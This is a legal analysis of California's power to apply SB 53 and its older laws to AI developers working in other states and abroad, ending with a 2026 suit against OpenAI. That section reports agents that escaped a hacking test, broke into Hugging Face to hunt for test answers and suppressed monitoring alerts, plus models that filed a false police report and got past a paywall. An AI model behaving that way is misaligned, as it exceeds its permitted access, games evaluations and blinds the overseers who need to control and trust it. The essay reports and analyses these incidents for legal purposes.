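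The company might point to the combined burden of every state's AI laws. Farlow does this and expects a patchwork messy enough to halt AI development. That seems exaggerated for rules like SB 53. Bullock describes the transparency provisions in New York and Illinois as substantially identical to California's, so a developer can reuse most of the same document. Some older cases treated inconsistent state rules as a problem in themselves, but Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that this test survives *Ross* except as part of *Pike* balancing. The company would have a stronger case if one state required a disclosure that another forbade.

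The pork producers could stop selling to California or keep separate herds for it. The AI company, however, can complain that it has no California sales of the new model to give up, and that it could escape SB 53 only by moving its managers and probably many of its researchers. A court could see such a move as a heavy burden just to avoid some paperwork, but it could equally say that a company can expect to follow the reporting rules of the state from which it runs its business.

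### What the climate disclosure cases add

Two California disclosure laws that cover companies' activity anywhere in the world have been in court for years. SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, eventually including those of their suppliers and customers. A company with one office in Los Angeles may therefore have to report emissions from a factory in Ohio. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.

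The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing, among other things, that California was regulating emissions in other states. In February 2025 a federal trial judge in Los Angeles dismissed that part of the case but let the groups continue with a claim under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel or restrict speech. In August 2025 the judge refused to block the laws while the case continued.

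The groups then appealed. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit stopped California from enforcing SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 go ahead. The court heard oral argument in January 2026 and may have ruled since then, so it is worth checking for a decision before relying on either law.

For SB 53, the dismissal of the geographic claim is encouraging, though one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. It suggests that a state may ask a company about its activity elsewhere without being treated as regulating that activity. The comparison works well for the San Francisco company, whose link to the state is even stronger than "doing business" there, but less well for a developer with no presence in California, because SB 53 does not contain the words "doing business."

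The surviving claim is a First Amendment objection to being made to publish views on catastrophic risk. A developer can raise this objection whether it trains its model in Texas or Fresno. The developer would probably direct it at the public framework, because a confidential summary for a state agency looks more like an ordinary regulatory filing.

### Whether training can be adapted to each state

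Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes the broadest constitutional argument against state rules on AI training in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review. He starts from the principle that no state may project its laws into another. A developer trains a frontier model over several months for use everywhere, and cannot train a separate one for each state. A state that makes a developer change how it trains therefore changes the product for the whole country, including millions of people who had no vote on the rule.

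Frazier thinks legislators have more or less admitted that they want their AI laws to have effects outside their states. He quotes the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who promised to keep "everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe". Newsom's hope of influencing policy beyond California would support Frazier's point equally well. Frazier calls the legislators' attitude a "savior complex" and argues that states don't gain extra power when Congress fails to act.

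He is largely right about the engineering. Developers can adapt a finished model to different places by fine-tuning it or filtering its answers, but repeating the main training run for each state would be prohibitively expensive. This sets training apart from most internet services. In 1997 a federal court struck down a New York law on online material harmful to minors, partly because a website then had no way to keep New Yorkers out. Goldsmith and Volokh point out that companies can now tell roughly where their users are. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require captions on CNN's online videos, since CNN could limit the captions to viewers in California. A developer can likewise block or alter a chatbot in one state, but the underlying model remains the same.

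The legal part of the argument is weaker. *Ross* rejected the claim that practical effects in other states are enough to invalidate a law, and Frazier concedes that few people accept the most extreme version, that a state may not affect anything outside its borders. His point that training is indivisible would count for more in Pike balancing, because a developer that cannot separate its California operations bears a greater burden. But four justices in *Ross* did not count the cost of giving up a preferred way of doing business, and Exxon had lost a similar argument about its national structure.

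Frazier wrote in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, and his main examples were New York and Colorado. California's best reply is that SB 53 prescribes no training method. The San Francisco company chooses its own data, design, safety tests and limits on risk, and can send the Texas data center the same job it would send without the law. The law does require it to tell people how it manages the danger, which it can do with a single framework.

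The reply leaves part of the problem unresolved. The company has to keep the promises in its framework, which raises the same difficulty as the two approvals in Texas. Managers who know that journalists and regulators will read the framework may well train more cautiously, but that is only an indirect effect, like the farmer's new barn. Frazier's argument would be much stronger against the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. It would also be stronger against a future law that specified which data developers must use or which tests a model must pass during training.

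Jay is suspicious even of disclosure. Some state laws make a company publish something before it may release a model, and he worries that the company then needs a state's permission to sell in the rest of the country. He calls this the "camel's nose into the tent". SB 53 requires a transparency report before or at deployment, but no official has to approve it, and the company in the test case never deploys its model. Kedem expects that courts could read a law with no geographic limit as covering only products used or sold in the state, which would avoid the constitutional question. That might help if the company did deploy its model but offered it only in Ohio. Such a reading would protect SB 53 from being struck down but could leave internal use uncovered, unless the court treated the reporting itself as the local conduct.

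### What the federal government could change

The Trump administration has tried to stop state AI laws through the courts as well as through Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them, partly by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to win in court or persuade the state to change the law or stop enforcing it. The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53 so far.

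The closest case brought by a private company concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI asked a federal judge to block the law and lost. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, arguing that transparency serves an important governmental interest. A ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53's publication requirements, even if the judges never discussed where the training took place.

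Congress could settle the matter directly, because when it regulates interstate commerce it can also preempt, or displace, state law on the subject. Two California cases about pigs show how much this matters. California won *Ross* because Congress had not legislated on the subject. It lost *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) because a federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California's law regulated how slaughterhouses handled pigs that could not walk and banned the sale of their meat. The Supreme Court held that even the sales ban was invalid, because it worked as an order to the slaughterhouses.

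An early attempt to preempt state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The proposal was a moratorium on enforcing most of these laws, which would have lasted ten years in its first version and five in a later one.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the draft would preempt for three years any state law "specifically targeting the development of AI models." States would keep their general laws, common-law claims such as product liability, and rules on the use or deployment of AI.

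The draft would have replaced SB 53 with a federal version, and Bullock found that parts of it copied California's text almost word for word. Trahan's office, in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), lists SB 53 among the laws the draft would "federalize" and AB 2013 among those it would preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill itself makes no such distinction. Both state laws would stop applying, but a federalized law would be replaced by a similar federal one.

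For the San Francisco company, the federal standard would have removed the argument about Texas, because Congress can regulate a data center in Texas as easily as one in California. State attorneys general would have shared the power to enforce the standard, so California's might have found it easier to act on a breach in Texas under federal law than under state law. The maximum penalty would also have risen from $1 million per violation to $1 million per day, or about $30 million for a month-long breach.

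The draft's effect on other state laws was less clear. It covered laws "specifically regulating" development, which it defined as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and safety evaluation. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does rather than what it is called, as the Supreme Court did in *Harris*. On that view, a state could not avoid preemption by presenting a training rule as a condition for selling the model. A law on children's use of chatbots might also be preempted if developers could comply only by changing how they train their models.

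It is unclear how that definition applies to a model that never leaves the company. If only release to outsiders counted as deployment, all internal use would come before deployment, and state rules on it could be preempted. But the draft's federal framework would have covered "internal and external deployment decisions", which suggests that internal use could count as deployment. A state law aimed only at internal use might then have survived, though SB 53's rules on internal use probably would not have, because the sponsors meant to federalize that law.

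Safety groups objected that the draft would give up too much state power. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but opposed passing it unless its preemption was narrowed.

The sponsors narrowed their June draft. On 23 July 2026 they introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's office says the new bill's preemption covers only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses, and leaves states their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized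 the June draft.

The narrower wording does not help SB 53, because catastrophic risk is its main subject. The company in the test case would have federal duties instead of California ones, and these might be stricter because the bill adds independent audits. A statement in the release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office describes coverage as tied to substantial spending on AI research and development. Such a test could cover a laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing, without counting its parent company's revenue.

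Until a bill like this becomes law, SB 53 stays in force and the company has to rely on the Constitution. H.R. 9925 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

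## Bring the developer to court and enforce the judgment

Even if SB 53 covers a violation and the Constitution lets California act on it, the Attorney General still has to bring the right company before a court, prove what happened and collect the penalty. Only the proof is likely to be difficult if the developer is a San Francisco company that trains its models in Texas, but the state could fail at any of these steps if the developer is a laboratory in London.

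### Where a company is at home

California lets its courts exercise jurisdiction over a defendant on any basis that the US Constitution permits. A court with general jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, including claims about events in another state or country.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014). Twenty-two residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker Daimler in a federal court in California. They alleged that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the country's military dictatorship kidnap, torture and kill workers between 1976 and 1983. None of the alleged abuse happened in California, so to establish the court's jurisdiction they relied on another subsidiary, Mercedes-Benz USA, which had three facilities in the state and was its largest supplier of luxury cars. Mercedes-Benz USA's California sales were 2.4 percent of Daimler's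 worldwide sales.

The justices ruled for Daimler. A company normally has to answer every kind of claim only where it is "at home", meaning where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business. Large sales in a state are not enough, because they would make Daimler at home everywhere it sold a lot of cars. The plaintiffs' lawyer had accepted that their theory would let a Polish driver hurt in a crash in Poland sue Daimler in California.

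A Delaware company whose managers run it from San Francisco is therefore at home in both Delaware and California. A California court can hear a claim against it even if the claim is about a data center in Texas. A developer incorporated and headquartered in Texas is not at home in California, even if millions of Californians use its chatbot and some of its engineers work in California.

### Claims connected to California

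When a company is not at home in California, the state needs specific jurisdiction. The company must have deliberately done something in or toward California, and the claim must arise out of or relate to that activity. If the state shows both, the company can still avoid jurisdiction by making a compelling case that a trial there would be unreasonable.

In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), people in Montana and Minnesota sued over accidents involving Ford cars. Ford had originally sold the cars in other states, so it argued that its business in Montana and Minnesota had not caused the claims. The Supreme Court held that a claim can "relate to" a company's activities without being caused by them. It let the suits proceed because Ford advertised, sold and serviced cars in both states, and the accidents had injured residents there.

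The same reasoning would help California sue a Texas developer that offers a new model to Californians without publishing a transparency report. It would help much less if the developer had broken its safety framework while guarding an unreleased model in Texas. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb* (2017), the Supreme Court did not let people from other states sue a drug maker in California over pills they had obtained elsewhere, although the company sold the same drug in California. The developer could similarly argue that selling one model to Californians does not expose it to a suit there over another. California's best answer is that SB 53 requires a framework covering all of a large developer's frontier models, including those it sells in California, but no court has decided whether that connection is enough for jurisdiction.

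California also cannot establish jurisdiction over a developer just because the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services are in the state. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot be the only link between a defendant and the state where the case is heard. A laboratory that has never done anything in California does not create a link by failing to send a report there.

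### What *Briskin* changed for online businesses

Companies that operate online could also once argue in the federal courts of the western states that they had not aimed their conduct at California because they treated it like everywhere else. The Ninth Circuit removed that defense in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025).

Brandon Briskin, a California resident, used his iPhone to buy athletic wear from a California retailer. Shopify, a Canadian company, ran the payment system, but its name did not appear on the form. Briskin alleged that Shopify had installed tracking software on his phone, used the data to build a profile of him and sold it. Shopify conceded that it could tell the phone was in California, but argued that it operated nationwide and that only 8 percent of its merchants were in the state.

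A trial judge and then three appeals judges agreed with Shopify, but a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed. The majority held that a business can aim its conduct at California without singling the state out. Otherwise, a company could direct its activities at all 50 states and avoid specific jurisdiction in every one. Thirty states, including conservative ones such as Mississippi and Indiana, and the District of Columbia had supported Briskin's position on jurisdiction.

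Judge Callahan dissented, finding that Shopify had not aimed its conduct at California. Eric Goldman, a law professor, considered the change drastic and titled his blog post *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025). But the majority kept the older rule that courts in California do not gain jurisdiction over a website's operator just because Californians can read the site. It left in place a decision in favor of a British bed and breakfast that had only advertised online.

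A developer that runs a chatbot has far more contact with its users than the bed and breakfast did, because it has user accounts, takes payments and can usually tell roughly where people are. A laboratory that only publishes research papers is much closer to the bed and breakfast. One that posts a model's weights for anyone to download falls somewhere between them, especially if another company hosts the files and the laboratory doesn't know who downloads them.

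The Attorney General would probably bring an SB 53 case in California's own courts, which can follow *Briskin*'s reasoning but are not bound by it. Even under *Briskin*, the claim must be connected to the company's California business. A London laboratory could still argue that a trial in California would be unreasonable because of the conflict with British authority, an argument Shopify did not press about Canadian authority.

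### Consent through business registration

A company can also consent to a court's power. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), a former railroad mechanic who had worked in Ohio and Virginia sued the railroad, then a Virginia company, in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania requires out-of-state companies to register before doing business there, and its law expressly gives its courts general jurisdiction over those that do. According to Inside Class Actions (2023), five justices agreed that the railroad had consented to the suit and that hearing it was "hardly unfair".

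California also requires companies to register and appoint someone in the state to receive legal papers, but its law does not treat registration as consent to general jurisdiction. The National Law Review reports that a federal judge in San Diego held this in a 2018 case, following an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. California's Supreme Court had reached the same conclusion in its 2016 *Bristol-Myers Squibb* ruling, according to the law firm BCLP. The US Supreme Court later reversed that ruling for other reasons.

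An AI company from Texas or London does not agree to answer every SB 53 claim in California just by registering an office there. The Legislature could copy Pennsylvania's law, but five of the nine justices in *Mallory* doubted that law was constitutional, even though the railroad lost. Justice Alito, who provided the fifth vote against the railroad, thought the law probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause, and the four dissenters thought it violated due process. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* warns that *Mallory* may tempt states to apply their laws to more conduct outside their borders.

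### A California parent and a foreign laboratory

A headquarters in California makes the parent company at home there, but not its subsidiaries. The Ninth Circuit had counted Mercedes-Benz USA's ties to California against its German parent, Daimler, because the subsidiary's work was so important that Daimler would otherwise have done it itself. In *Daimler*, the Supreme Court rejected that test because it would have exposed foreign companies to every kind of claim wherever they had a subsidiary or affiliate.

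If the developer is a London laboratory, California would be trying to use the parent company's ties to the state to establish jurisdiction over the subsidiary. The Ninth Circuit considered that situation in *Ranza v. Nike* (2015), an employee's discrimination claim against Nike's Dutch subsidiary. Nike has its headquarters in Oregon and was closely involved in the subsidiary's business, but the court found no general jurisdiction over the Dutch company there because the two were genuinely separate. California would need the kind of evidence required to pierce the corporate veil.

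The state might have specific jurisdiction over the laboratory because of the laboratory's own activities in California. If it runs a model on its own servers for Californian users, it has a substantial connection to the state even if its parent collects the subscription fees. The connection is weaker if it gives the finished weights to its parent and has no say in who uses them. Engineers who travel to San Francisco to plan a training run could also create a connection, but mainly for claims about that run.

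Before deciding whether the court has jurisdiction over a company, a judge can let the state collect evidence about the company's ties to California. The trial judge in *Daimler* allowed the plaintiffs to do this, while the one in *Briskin* refused. An Attorney General who asks to do the same should probably have specific questions, such as who approved a training run and where they were working that day.

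The state can avoid much of this difficulty by suing the parent for its own conduct. If staff in California started the training run or made a false statement about the laboratory's safeguards, the state has a defendant that is at home there. But it still has to prove that the parent itself owed a duty under SB 53 and broke it.

### Evidence in California and other states

Suing the parent also lets the state demand documents in the parent's "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are. A San Francisco developer cannot withhold its job logs just because they are on a server in Texas.

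A parent may control documents in its subsidiary's offices. Federal courts in California treat a company as controlling documents if it has a legal right to obtain them on demand, and a parent that owns all the shares often has that right. An investor with 30 percent may not, unless a contract gives it access. A research agreement between the parent and the laboratory could be valuable evidence, because it may entitle the parent to test results, incident reports or copies of the model.

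*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to give its risk staff a way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The developer must normally share those reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least every three months. A warning about a Tennessee data center should therefore appear in records at headquarters and could help show what managers knew.

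Evidence held by companies outside the case is harder to get. The owner of a rented data center may have the entry records and employ the technician who copied the weights, but a California subpoena has no direct force in Tennessee. Under a uniform law that Tennessee and most other states have adopted, the Attorney General's lawyers would take the California subpoena to a court clerk in the Tennessee county where the evidence is, and the clerk would issue a local subpoena with the same terms. If the owner objected, a Tennessee judge would rule on the objection.

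This procedure is routine and usually cheap, but it works much better when the state knows what to ask for. It doesn't force the technician to travel to California for a trial, so lawyers would normally question the technician near home and use the recorded answers in court. If the developer's contract lets it demand the entry records from the data center's owner, the state can ask the developer for them and may not need the Tennessee court.

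### Evidence in the United Kingdom

If the records or witnesses are in London and the state cannot make the parent produce them, the state can use the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, which lets a court in one country ask a court in another for help. A California judge would send a letter of request to the British authorities, and an English judge could then order a witness to answer questions or hand over documents.

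The United Kingdom does not accept the broad requests for documents that are common in American lawsuits. A letter of request has to identify particular documents, so a request for "everything about the training run" would fail. A request for the log of who accessed one model's weights during a named week would have a better chance. But the state may not know such a log exists until someone inside the company mentions it.

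The Convention covers only "civil or commercial matters", and the laboratory could argue that a state's suit for a penalty is closer to a prosecution. In a case about Norwegian taxes, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed a request for evidence because both countries treated the proceedings as civil. That reasoning would help California, since SB 53 calls for a civil penalty in a civil action.

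In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts do not have to use the Convention when the company with the documents is already before them. A judge should still consider the other country's interests, including any privacy law that limits what the company can send. California will therefore usually do better to seek the London records from a parent that controls them than to send a letter to London.

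### What the penalty is worth

SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation becomes less significant as companies grow.

| Annual revenue | Maximum penalty as a share of revenue | Time needed to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| $350 billion | 0.0003% | 90 seconds |

The last row represents a company about the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2024. For comparison, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, and $1 million would cover about 35 minutes at that rate.

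If a court treated four missing quarterly summaries as four violations, the maximum penalty would be $4 million. Five maximum penalties would equal 1 percent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold, but it would take 3,500 to reach 1 percent for the company in the last row. A large developer would probably worry more about having to hand over its documents and answer questions in court than about the penalties.

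### Collecting in California and other states

Collecting from a San Francisco developer should be easy. If it refused to pay, the state could seize money from its bank accounts, place a claim on its property or collect from customers who owe it money. A judge could also order a manager who lives nearby to answer questions about where the company keeps its assets. A Texas developer with a California office has less to seize in California, but its computers, bank accounts and customers' unpaid bills there could easily be worth $1 million.

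A developer's staff in California are less useful for collecting a penalty than its assets there. An engineer working from home in Oakland can help prove that the company acted in the state, but the state cannot take the engineer's own property to pay the company's penalty.

If all the company's assets are in another state, California would have to ask a court there to enforce the judgment. The Constitution generally requires states to honor one another's court judgments, with a disputed exception for penal judgments, which punish an offense against the public instead of compensating someone for a private wrong.

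The exception comes from *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the case most often cited for refusing to enforce a penalty. A New York law made company officers liable for their company's debts if they signed false reports. A creditor named Huntington won a judgment under that law, but Maryland's courts refused to enforce it because they considered it a penalty. The US Supreme Court said that no country's courts enforce another's penal laws, but found that this law gave a creditor a private remedy. It therefore reversed the Maryland decision and ordered the judgment enforced.

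The Nevada Supreme Court applied the exception against Oakland in *City of Oakland v. Desert Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (2011). An advertising company had kept an illegal billboard in the city for 1,520 days, and a California court ordered it to pay $124,000 in civil penalties, $263,000 in profits from the billboard, and about $92,000 in costs and legal fees. *High court could weigh in on a California-Nevada spat* (Iafolla, 2012) reports that the company had closed its California operations. Oakland tried to collect in Nevada and lost four to three.

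The majority considered that a public body had brought the case, that private citizens apparently could not have done so, and that the law's purpose was to strengthen enforcement of zoning rules. SB 53 looks similar because only the Attorney General can sue for its penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and does not compensate anyone. The Nevada court also refused to enforce the part of the judgment that took away the company's profits, so adding a claim for profits would not necessarily solve California's problem.

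The three dissenters had a strong argument. They distinguished between asking Nevada to apply Oakland's billboard rules and asking it to honor a judgment that a California court had issued. The US Supreme Court had left open in 1935 whether penal judgments for money deserve recognition, and it did not take up Oakland's case. The dissenters also pointed out that Nevada's law on judgments from other countries excludes fines, but its law on judgments from other states does not.

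In Texas, where several large data centers stand, an appeals court recognized the penal exception in 2003. But the State of Texas' *Petitioner's Memorandum of Law Opposing Respondent's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argues that there is no such exception for money judgments. Texas had won a judgment, including a $100,000 civil penalty, against a New York doctor accused of prescribing abortion pills to a Texas patient. The doctor had not appeared in the Texas court, and a New York county clerk refused to file the judgment.

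The Ulster County Clerk (2025) replied that the judgment was penal and that New York's shield law, which protects abortion providers from other states' legal actions, required the refusal. A New York judge dismissed Texas's case in October (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Texas appealed in May 2026, according to *Texas Appeals As Ulster Clerk Stands Firm In Abortion Judgment Showdown* (2026), an AI-assisted Hoodline story.

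California could quote Texas's argument if it ever had to collect an SB 53 penalty there. Texas's courts would not have to accept it, since it is only a position the state's lawyers took in another case. California would also face an awkward comparison, because it has a shield law too. Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama have asked the US Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the shield laws of California, New York and Massachusetts. The defendant states' *Brief in Opposition*, filed in November 2026, urges the justices not to take the case. If the justices take it, their ruling could affect how much states must help enforce one another's judgments.

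### Collecting from a laboratory abroad

The constitutional duty to honor judgments applies between American states and does not bind a court in London. English courts have long refused to collect other countries' fines and penalties. Huntington's judgment was an exception there too, because the judges in London who heard his appeal from Canada decided that the New York law was not penal. An SB 53 penalty would be much harder to present as a private remedy.

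A laboratory with no American assets might therefore ignore the lawsuit. The Attorney General could win by default, but the laboratory could still argue later that the California court never had power over it. If a court rejected that argument, the laboratory would usually have lost its chance to dispute the violation itself. Ignoring the lawsuit is risky if the laboratory expects to keep money or property in California later.

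The state may be able to collect money owed to the laboratory. If California customers owe the laboratory subscription fees, a court could order them to pay the state instead. A court could do the same with a California parent that owes the laboratory payment under a research contract. This would not make the parent liable for the penalty, because it would only be paying a debt it already owed. If the parent funds the laboratory by buying new shares whenever it chooses, there may be no debt to collect.

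## Use general state law: the 2026 suit against OpenAI

California's main enforcement case against an AI developer so far is Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, over how the company tests unreleased models. The suit uses the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which are much older and broader than SB 53. Neither law depends on computing thresholds or revenue, so Bonta does not have to prove that anyone is a frontier developer, though he still has to connect OpenAI's conduct to California.

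### From the intrusion to the lawsuit

In July 2026, agents running on two of OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how good the models were at hacking. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack lasting about two and a half days. The state counts about 700 agents, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Two models can account for that many agents because a developer can run hundreds of copies of each. Hugging Face concluded that the agents, which accessed five customer datasets, were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

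Other states announced action before California did. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter on 4 August, criticizing the company for not confirming that its test environment was isolated. Later that month, Alabama began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

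Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the state was also monitoring the rest of the AI industry. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* explains that Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

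The state alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that the company acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

OpenAI disputes this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

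The point about other laboratories has some support. Four nonprofits had sued five developers in the same court four days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that Anthropic's models sent a false report to police in Philadelphia and got past a paywall to Georgia's vote count data. But a company normally cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors behaved just as badly.

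### Why SB 53 did not cover the intrusion

State officials decided that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had lost control of its models, but a loss of control meets the threshold only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody appears to have been hurt.

The Act's category for models that deceive their developers does not require an injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the Act as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading may be too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, which a model can show without deceiving its developer. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have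 needed evidence of deception and of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of these conditions depends on location. If the attack had shut down a hospital's computers and killed a patient, OpenAI would have had to report it, even if the models were running in Texas.

SB 53 could still matter because it requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to do the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI adopted that policy as its framework under SB 53, failing to follow it would violate the Act whether or not anyone was hurt.

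### What the two older laws add

The Unfair Competition Law bans any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law. Bonta could therefore support this claim with a breach of SB 53, although the complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute.

A "fraudulent" practice is one that is likely to mislead the public. The state alleges that OpenAI assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The state does not have to show that a particular customer believed the assurances and lost money as a result.

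"Unfair" is the vaguest of the three terms and potentially the most useful to the state, because it can cover conduct that no specific law forbids. No California statute specifies how a developer must isolate a test environment. Bonta could argue that testing dangerous models in a badly secured environment is still unfair, because the company gets the benefit while outsiders bear much of the risk. OpenAI could reply that a judge should not use such a general term to create technical rules that the Legislature has not adopted.

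A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, such as when a factory's fumes make a whole neighborhood ill. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. The state does not have to prove a false statement or a breach of another law for this claim, but it has to show that the danger is continuing if it wants a court to order OpenAI to end the danger. OpenAI will probably point to its changes since July, which include more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access.

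Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures help the state show that the danger continued, but they also support OpenAI's claim that it was open about the risk.

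Both laws avoid some of the problems in SB 53 because they apply before a model is released and regardless of which company counts as its developer. But they give OpenAI much less advance notice of what it must do. SB 53 lists the documents a developer has to publish, whereas a company learns exactly what "unfair" means for AI testing only after a court has ruled.

### Which OpenAI companies are defendants

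California sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation is the original nonprofit under a new name. In a court filing made before its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) described the nonprofit as a Delaware corporation, formed in December 2015, with its principal place of business in San Francisco. OpenAI Group, the for-profit business, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' profits. OpenAI adopted this structure in 2025 after reaching an agreement with Bonta, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors.

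That power does not by itself make the Foundation responsible for the tests. The state would have to show what the Foundation did, such as approving the safety policies or making misleading statements about them, or why a court should disregard the separation between the two companies. In the complaint, the state calls both companies "OpenAI", which avoids the question for now.

California named two OpenAI companies, but the group has others. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and PPC Land (2026) reports that it named five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. California may not have named the company that employs the engineers or rents the computers. However, it also sued "Does 1-100", placeholders that allow it to add defendants as it learns who they are. It could use job logs and contracts to identify them.

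California has a separate power over the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity. The Attorney General supervises charitable assets in the state. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation argues that these include the assets of a nonprofit incorporated elsewhere if it built them up in California and has its main office there. Charity law could help Bonta question how the OpenAI Foundation oversees the business, but it would not help him against Google or Meta, which are ordinary companies.

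### What ties the case to California

OpenAI's simplest connection to California is its San Francisco headquarters. It runs both defendants from there, so a California court should have general jurisdiction over them, but California's laws do not necessarily apply to everything they do. In *Sullivan v. Oracle*, the California Supreme Court held that the Unfair Competition Law does not govern conduct outside the state. No court has yet interpreted SB 53 that way, so on this point Bonta may have a harder task than he would under SB 53.

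Bonta therefore needs to show that OpenAI did something wrong in California. His claim that the company misled the public is the safest, since it presumably wrote and approved its safety assurances at its California headquarters. The claim would be much the same if the test had run in Texas, Virginia or Japan, so OpenAI would gain little from arguing about where the servers were. It can still argue that the assurances were true, or too vague to mislead anyone.

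The claim about unsafe testing is easier to challenge. The state blames OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models without proper oversight and an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI could argue that these decisions, like Oracle's overtime policy, were not violations in themselves and became harmful only when the agents ran on servers in another state. Bonta's best reply is that the people who should have been watching the test were in San Francisco, and that their failure to watch it was the unfair practice. Staff lists and monitoring logs would show whether the facts support that reply.

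The known victims do little to connect the case to California. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, and the other targets mentioned in the state's introduction include foreign government databases with health information. The state argues that a future incident could put any product or service that uses the internet at risk, and therefore millions of Californians. But the same is true of people in every other state, so this argument would let all 50 states sue over the same test. Bonta would have a stronger nuisance claim if he could identify a California hospital, school or business that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

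The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this accusation as much prominence as the hacking. A San Francisco company answers a California subpoena in California, even if it has to retrieve records from elsewhere. A court could order OpenAI to hand over the missing information without deciding whether the tests were unlawful.

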